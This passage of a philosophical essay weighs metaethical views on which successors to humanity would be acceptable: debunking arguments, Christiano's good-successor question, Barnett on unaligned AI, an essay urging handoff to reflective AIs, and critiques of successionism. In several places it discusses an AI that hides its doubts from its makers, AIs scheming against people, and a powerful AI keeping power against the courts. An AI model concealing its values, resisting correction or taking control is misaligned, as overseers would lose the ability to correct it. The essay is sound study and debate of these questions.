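Reasoning without any special insight might explain some of what remains. A man who thinks it wrong to whip his neighbour but all right to whip his slave has to find a relevant difference between them or give up one of those opinions. If enough people find no difference, concern for others will spread. Huemer can ask why people don't make their views consistent by accepting the whipping of neighbours too, or why skin colour stopped seeming relevant. One answer is that the neighbours would object, and that slaves and women also gained more power to object.

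Huemer shows that genes alone can't explain recent moral change, but Street never said they could, since she allows for culture and reflection. His claim that truth best explains what genes leave unexplained is weaker. Suppose the probability of a liberal trend is 60% if his account is true, and 40% if only wealth, imitation and a taste for consistency drive moral change. Observing the trend would then raise someone's confidence in his account from 50% to only 60%.

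The convergence view requires that people would keep liberal values after reflection, but not that Huemer's realism is true. The trend toward liberal values is at least some evidence that people would keep them, because many have done so after hearing their opponents' views.

### Should we pass on values that we have reason to doubt?

Dale and Saad consider what debunking arguments imply for people who want to give values to powerful AI systems. The boldest such argument concludes that our values are deeply mistaken and that we have no way to correct them. If we accepted it, we could not make even a reasonable guess about which values to give them. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help, because our belief that it should do so would also be in doubt.

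Dale and Saad think narrower debunking arguments are more plausible. For example, we may believe that human interests count for more than those of animals or digital minds only because our ancestors gained by favouring their own group. Someone who finds this convincing might set that belief aside, give it less weight, or ask digital minds what they want before deciding. Debunking a belief can also bring back moral views that we dismissed only because they clashed with it.

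Debunking arguments can matter even if we leave moral truth aside and pass on whatever people want, because people may want their values to take account of good arguments, including debunking ones. Suppose a man thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief if he understood how it evolved. If what is right for him depends on what he would think when fully informed, the evolutionary facts count against his belief even though no independent moral truth is involved. So the attitude-dependent form of the origin view avoids Street's dilemma, but some inherited values may still be debunked.

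A machine might also encounter these arguments after training and change its values in ways its makers did not expect. Dale and Saad doubt that anyone could hide the arguments from a very capable system. Teaching the system to respond to them is also risky, because it may notice that humans, who are themselves products of selection, chose its values for their own reasons. It might then keep its doubts to itself. Dale and Saad compare it to a child with a strict religious upbringing who puts off thinking about her doubts until she has left home.

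They conclude that a powerful system should err towards changing its values too little, so long as people can correct it later. A system that ignores a good debunking argument keeps a mistake that someone may still fix, but one that accepts a bad argument could do permanent harm. This assumes that the system's starting values are tolerable. A slaveholding society that followed the same advice would have handed slavery down to its heirs, and correcting it would have depended on their willingness to do so.

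To guard against sudden changes, Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. As a test, they would give the members invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person (who, unknown to them, does not exist) in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would be enough to prevent the killing.

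The parliament depends on its members making different mistakes. If each of three members has a 20% chance of accepting a bad argument, and they judge independently, the chance that all three accept it is less than 1%. If they are the same system in three roles, that chance could be as high as 20%. Dale and Saad's illustration uses three copies of GPT-4, trained further to hold different views, so a flaw in the original model might remain in all three.

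## Which successors to humanity does each view approve?

Dale and Saad ask which values to give to an AI system. If the system became powerful enough, the people who chose its values would also be choosing a successor to humanity. Suppose we had to leave the future to one of four successors:

- our own descendants, after their values have drifted far from ours
- a civilisation of aliens
- an AI that reflects well but that nobody built to want what we want
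- an AI that carries out the preferences people have today and never reflects on them.

The origin view gives two sets of answers, because "ours" can refer to our descendants or to the values we hold now.

| Successor | Origin view, if descent matters | Origin view, if present values matter | Convergence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted descendants | Yes | No, if they have drifted far | Yes, if they still reflect well |
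| Aliens | No | Only if their values resemble ours | Yes, if reflection leads them to the good endpoint |
| Reflective AI | No, unless an AI can be a descendant | Only if it protects what we value | Yes, if reflection leads it to the good endpoint |
| Obedient AI | Yes, if it serves our descendants | Yes | Only if people can keep changing its instructions |

It is hard to say how far our descendants' values will drift. In an online discussion about AI successors, one participant expected the values of our descendants in a million years to seem about as ridiculous to him as making paperclips. Another replied that a caveman would be horrified that we have no caves or campfires, until he learned that our houses are warmer. On this view, people keep wanting comfort, company and knowledge but find better ways to pursue them. The first participant pointed out that even very old drives could disappear,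 since people might one day live as computer copies that do not reproduce sexually.

On the convergence view, an obedient AI that regularly asks people what they want could be a good servant while they go on reflecting, but one that kept to its first instructions forever would be among the worst successors. If a town in 1900 had told such an AI to keep women out of the professions, it might still be doing so. If the AI had instead asked the townspeople every year what they wanted, they could have changed the instruction.

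### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Researchers often call an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what the people it works for want. In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano asked whether we should ever be glad to hand the universe to an AI that is not aligned. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* later analysed his post. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He is thinking mainly about what the AI would do with other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on Earth.

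If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. Christiano guesses that an unaligned AI's flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value we lost by failing to align it, though he says that more thought could change this figure to 0% or to above 90%. If unaligned AIs are worth 25 on average, and none is worse than extinction, at most about 28% of them can be good successors, since 25/90 ≈ 0.28.

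Some successors could be worse than extinction. An AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of workers that felt pain, if pain made them work better. One reader pointed out that even a worthless AI could be worse than extinction by nuclear war, because it would take galaxies that aliens might otherwise eventually settle.

Christiano warns against confusing whether an AI deserves moral concern with whether it wants good things. The alien hunter's pain mattered even before she cared about anyone else's, but that would have been a poor reason to put her in charge of others. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* compares AI with animals. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration because they can suffer, but few of those people would want a chimpanzee to govern them.

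People who say we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they do, often compare them to children. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, pursuing something like profit. He also worries that companies will build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts their goals looks cruel. But refusing AIs all sympathy could also be a terrible mistake. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from being dangerous to us without mistreating them.

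### Would we swap worlds with a simulated civilisation?

Christiano argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors by describing a plan he calls "completely insane". We would simulate a planet like Earth and let evolution run until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. Then we would show its members the real world and let them take over. They count as an unaligned AI because nobody built them to do what we want. They might live a thousand times faster than we do, and would be in less danger from ecological disaster and from any AI they went on to build.

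If every civilisation handed over its world in this way, each would give up its own world and beings like it would take over another. That seems better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. A selfish civilisation could cheat by keeping its own world and accepting a second one. We would therefore test the simulated people first, and hand our world over only to those who would do the same for others rather than risk extinction. If one civilisation in ten passed, we would need about ten attempts to find one.

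The people we choose must also be good at choosing. Suppose each civilisation has a 50% chance of aligning its own AI, and otherwise realises in time that it can't and hands over to another. If its test picks a suitable civilisation with probability t, and a wrong choice ends the chain badly, the chance G that things end well is

G = 0.5 + 0.5tG, so G = 0.5/(1 − 0.5t)

This is 91% if the test is right nine times in ten, but only 67% if it is right half the time. A sceptic in the discussion doubted that we could predict aliens' behaviour with any accuracy, since we know so little about how their societies would work.

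Christiano's argument depends on the golden rule, which he finds compelling even when the other side can offer nothing in return. We also have a selfish reason to follow the plan, because we might be the simulated people, and somebody may be watching to see whether we would hand over our world. A defender of the origin view could accept the swap as a trade that gives beings like us a future elsewhere. A defender of the convergence view would need to know more, because a civilisation that treats strangers fairly could still use its galaxies for something we would find empty even after long reflection.

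Christiano thinks we should strongly prefer to build an aligned AI, even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. An aligned AI has option value because it would let us keep thinking and hand over control later if we still wanted to, whereas we probably couldn't take control back from a successor. He sees a good successor as a backup plan in case alignment proves too difficult.

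### Is a good successor simply an aligned one?

One reader thought Christiano's question about when an unaligned AI would be valuable was empty. The reader argued that we would trust a simulated civilisation with the universe only if we expected it to do roughly what we think good, and that an AI that met this condition would already be aligned.

Christiano and the reader were using "aligned" differently. For Christiano, an assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them is aligned even if he prefers oranges, because she is trying to do what he wants. The alien hunter isn't aligned in this sense, since she reached her values without trying to please us. The reader would call her aligned because she wants what we would want. The objection is correct if we use the word the reader's way, but we still have to work out which beings are like her.

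It is also unclear whose standard we are using when we call a successor good. Another reader suggested asking whether we could imagine wanting what the successor wants if we changed only inessential facts about ourselves. A woman who loves opera can imagine having grown up with jazz, so she might welcome a world full of jazz. But she may be unable to imagine being herself and not caring whether children suffer. The reader had no good answer to which facts are essential, and two people who love opera may disagree about whether that love is one of them.

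### Does it matter whether the successor is human?

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs than Christiano is. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compares what three moral outlooks imply.

| Outlook | Aligning AI | Delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total well-being | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Preserve the human species | Clearly good | Good if AI poses a real risk to the species |
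| Help people who are alive now or soon will be | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below 1 in 3 |

Barnett argues that an unaligned AI might well be conscious. Octopuses seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with us was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness may arise in many kinds of mind. A man's wish for a luxury watch seems no nobler to Barnett than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and satisfying either could make someone happy. He also expects AIs to pick up many human ideas about what matters from their training data. Humans are not very utilitarian themselves. For example, most would rather preserve wild habitats than change them to make animals happier.

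He rejects the second outlook as speciesist. It would let us delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, during which billions of people would die, to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. The 1-in-3 figure comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which people who still value extra wealth highly when they are already rich will accept such a risk for the wealth AI could bring. People for whom extra wealth soon matters little will be much more cautious, unless AI also makes them live longer.

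One reader answered with Christiano's point that humans who have kept control can still let AIs have the universe if AIs turn out to deserve it. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special. Everyone now alive will die and be replaced by a new generation, so he thinks we are choosing only how we are replaced. Another participant added that keeping that option open is worthwhile only if the people in control would eventually use it well.

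A critic used a simple model to argue for human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If an aligned AI gives each human set equal weight, yours gets 1/1,000. If an unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, the expected weight of yours is 1/1,000,000. Barnett asked why the same reasoning would not make us fear the next generation, whose values we don't know either. The critic worried about that a little, but thought we would have much more in common with future humans than with AIs.

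The model assumes that AIs draw their values at random, so we cannot use it to predict how similar they will be to us. Barnett's "default" AI is more like an employee who does not share all her employer's wishes but has absorbed much of the same culture. The critic had been imagining an AI less like us. Barnett and the critic came to agree that aligning AI might be neutral or even harmful by utilitarian standards, but the critic still favored humans because some of them are known to care about everyone's well-being.

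Barnett's three outlooks leave out someone who wants humans to stay in charge because they are still working out what is good. She need not value the species for its own sake, and would accept AIs in their place if the AIs were better at working this out. But she isn't a total utilitarian, because she doesn't claim to know yet what conclusions reflection should lead to.

### Should we hand decisions to AIs that reflect?

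In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay published by Forethought in June, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral arguments. We should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming against us. They should also be excellent at philosophy and far more intelligent than us, with stable wishes and a record of good decisions in less important work, such as running a company. They should not want to fix their present values forever.

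Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one. The blogger also guesses that an unguided world, where people carry on much as they do now, would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If both guesses are right, leaving humans in charge without guidance would lose more than 99% of the possible value. One reason is that moral theories disagree sharply about the best use of resources. Some philosophers think adding any happy life makes the world better, while others think the life must be happy enough. The first group might consider a galaxy crowded with barely happy people nearly ideal, while the second might consider it worse than an empty one.

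On this account, advice from AIs would not be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they accept. Many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Keeping control would not spare us an alien future either, unless we fixed our present values, as the ancient Egyptians might have fixed theirs. If we let our values drift, they will probably end up strange to us anyway. But drifting may be less bad than handing over power and perhaps only being able to watch, because people whose values change slowly can object along the way and sometimes turn back.

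The essay also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Someone who holds the origin view might accept this because it protects most of what people now care about. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if most future minds are digital, giving them political rights would be one way to hand over power, and excluding them would leave most minds without a say. However, if digital minds could vote, anyone able to copy one a million times could win any election.

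If there are moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to follow them. If there aren't, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to act as a parliament of the theories people would hold after reflecting, in which a theory that half of them would hold gets half the votes. Bentham's Bulldog also praises similar wording in the document that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good by the standard of a "true, universal ethics", if one exists. If not, the standard is a privileged "basin of consensus" that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways people endorse. If there is no such basin, the standard is the document's own ideals, refined by reflection that people committed to them would accept. This order puts the convergence view first, with a fallback closer to the origin view.

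It is hard to know when an AI would be ready to take over from humans, and the case for handing over depends on a test that nobody has yet designed. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers are split almost evenly between three families of moral theory, and the man who wants a few great people to rule could impress many of them with his careful reasoning. The essay compares giving humans a veto over wiser AIs to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But a beginner can see that Carlsen wins his games, whereas we have no similar record of who has been right about ethics.

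### Can one generation choose the values of the next?

In *The Abolition of Man*, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined a time when a few people, whom he called "the conditioners", had learned to decide what all later people would value. Lewis thought this power, which we tend to see as humanity's conquest of nature, would give a few hundred people power over billions. Even if later generations had wonderful machines, the conditioners would already have decided how people would use them.

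Lewis accepted the teaching of values, but he believed that an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, bound teachers as much as pupils. He compared a Roman father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country, and believes it himself, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. He compared a father who teaches this without believing it, because brave sons are useful, to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. He concluded that all rule is tyranny without belief in objective value.

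Carlsmith replies that Lewis's argument gives us a reason to fear that there is no Tao, but no reason to believe there is one. If Lewis were right, antirealist parents would also be tyrants whenever they taught a child to share. A small child has few settled values to respect, so her parents cannot avoid shaping her.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis confused changing someone's values with deciding who will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create a person who loves only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create someone who loves joy. The person you created is glad to exist and acts on his own reasons, even if you could predict his choices, so you have not enslaved him. Breaking into an existing paperclip lover's house and rewiring her brain while she slept would be very different.

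Training an AI may be more like the second case. Developers adjust a system repeatedly, and at some stage it might have values and not want them to change. Carlsmith thinks we could be justified in altering such a system to stop it from killing people, just as we could shoot a murderer with a drug that made him gentle. But the need to prevent killings would not justify altering a peaceful creature who only wanted to stack paperclips in her own garden.

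A realist who holds the convergence view can reply to Lewis that she and her successors are bound by the same moral truth. But even if she knew that truth, she would not be entitled to force it on people. Someone who holds the origin view can reply that respect for other people's choices is one of the values she wants to pass on. On either view, doing nothing would not leave the next generation free of influence, because chance and other people would shape it instead.

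### Do people believe in succession because it comforts them?

Some people think humanity should give way to AI, or at least not mind if it does. Critics call this successionism. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the view may spread because it makes people feel better. An engineer who builds AI despite knowing it could be dangerous may find it painful to think about what she is doing. She also wants to be on the winning side and dreads becoming useless. Believing that AIs are our rightful heirs relieves all of this, because it lets her see herself as a hero rather than a danger to her children.

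Kulveit shows how people could build a belief in successionism from ideas that already appeal to them. They may have learned to widen their moral concern, to see technology as progress, or to despise humanity for its cruelty. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", a phrase that draws on parental feeling to make the belief more appealing. Kulveit considers successionism both false and dangerous, but says this part of his argument is about why it spreads, not whether it is true.

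Kulveit gives us a reason to put less weight on how many engineers believe in succession, but a comforting belief can still be true, so we still have to answer their arguments. One of his readers noted that someone could write a similar essay about people who warn of AI disaster, since it can be exciting to think that one is saving the world. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about that belief.

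He makes a separate case against succession. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would probably have to use force or trickery. Humans could also become much wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding. Even if some kind of succession might be good one day, the kind we are likely to get if nobody intervenes might not be. We also understand consciousness and value so poorly that we might destroy something precious without knowing it. These are mostly reasons not to hand over the future now, and people on both sides of our dispute can accept them. His claim that extinction would betray our ancestors' sacrifices depends more on loyalty to our own species.

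Another critic compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic trees that are greener than real ones. People who love a forest may not be able to list everything they love about it, so a replacement built from their list could leave out something important. A reader replied that a forest could be better, for example if it had no ticks and brought back the giant chestnut trees that once grew in the eastern United States. He would not replace every forest with it, but would be delighted if one existed somewhere. Cohen's conservatism allows this, because we can plant a new forest without cutting down an old one.

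The critic also says that we may defend our place in the world without proving that we deserve it. The reader asked why the owners of AI companies, or the AIs, could not say the same. If everyone pursued their own aims, succession might happen anyway.

### What if we can't undo the choice?

Suppose a future under human control is worth 60, while a handover now would be worth 100 if the successor is good and 0 if it isn't. Let c be our confidence that it is good, so that handing over now is worth 100c. If we wait, we lose a fraction d of the future's value through delay and accidents. But if the successor is good, we have a chance q of finding this out and acting on it. If we never mistake a bad successor for a good one, waiting is worth

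(1 − d)(60 + 40cq)

| Loss from waiting (d) | Chance of learning and acting (q) | Hand over now only if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 87% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% |
| 5% | 0% | 57% |
| 30% | 50% | 49% |

The figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree about option value. Christiano expects people to learn something by waiting. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to ignore much of what they learn, which lowers q, and Barnett points to the people who would die during the wait, which raises d.

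Doubt about which view is right lowers c. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of reaching the good endpoint, we are 50% confident in the convergence view, and the origin view gives the AI no credit. Then c is only 40%, and we should wait in every row of the table. This assumes that we can measure a loss on one view against a gain on the other, which is doubtful because the end of human friendship and a missed moral truth have no common unit.

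People who hold different views on this question can still agree about some choices. A handover could permanently destroy what is valuable on the origin view, while waiting usually only postpones what is best on the convergence view. But people can also make a permanent mistake while they remain in control. If a government told an obedient AI to enforce today's values forever, nobody could change those values through reflection. On the convergence view, this could be as great a loss as handing over to the wrong successor. It is not clearly good on the origin view either, since many people value being able to change their minds.

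Someone who is unsure between the two views therefore has reason to oppose both handing control to AIs early and permanently fixing present values. She could let AIs advise people and make decisions that people can reverse. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process by which humans could take back control after an early handover. A law alone would not be enough, because an AI strong enough to ignore the courts could keep its power.
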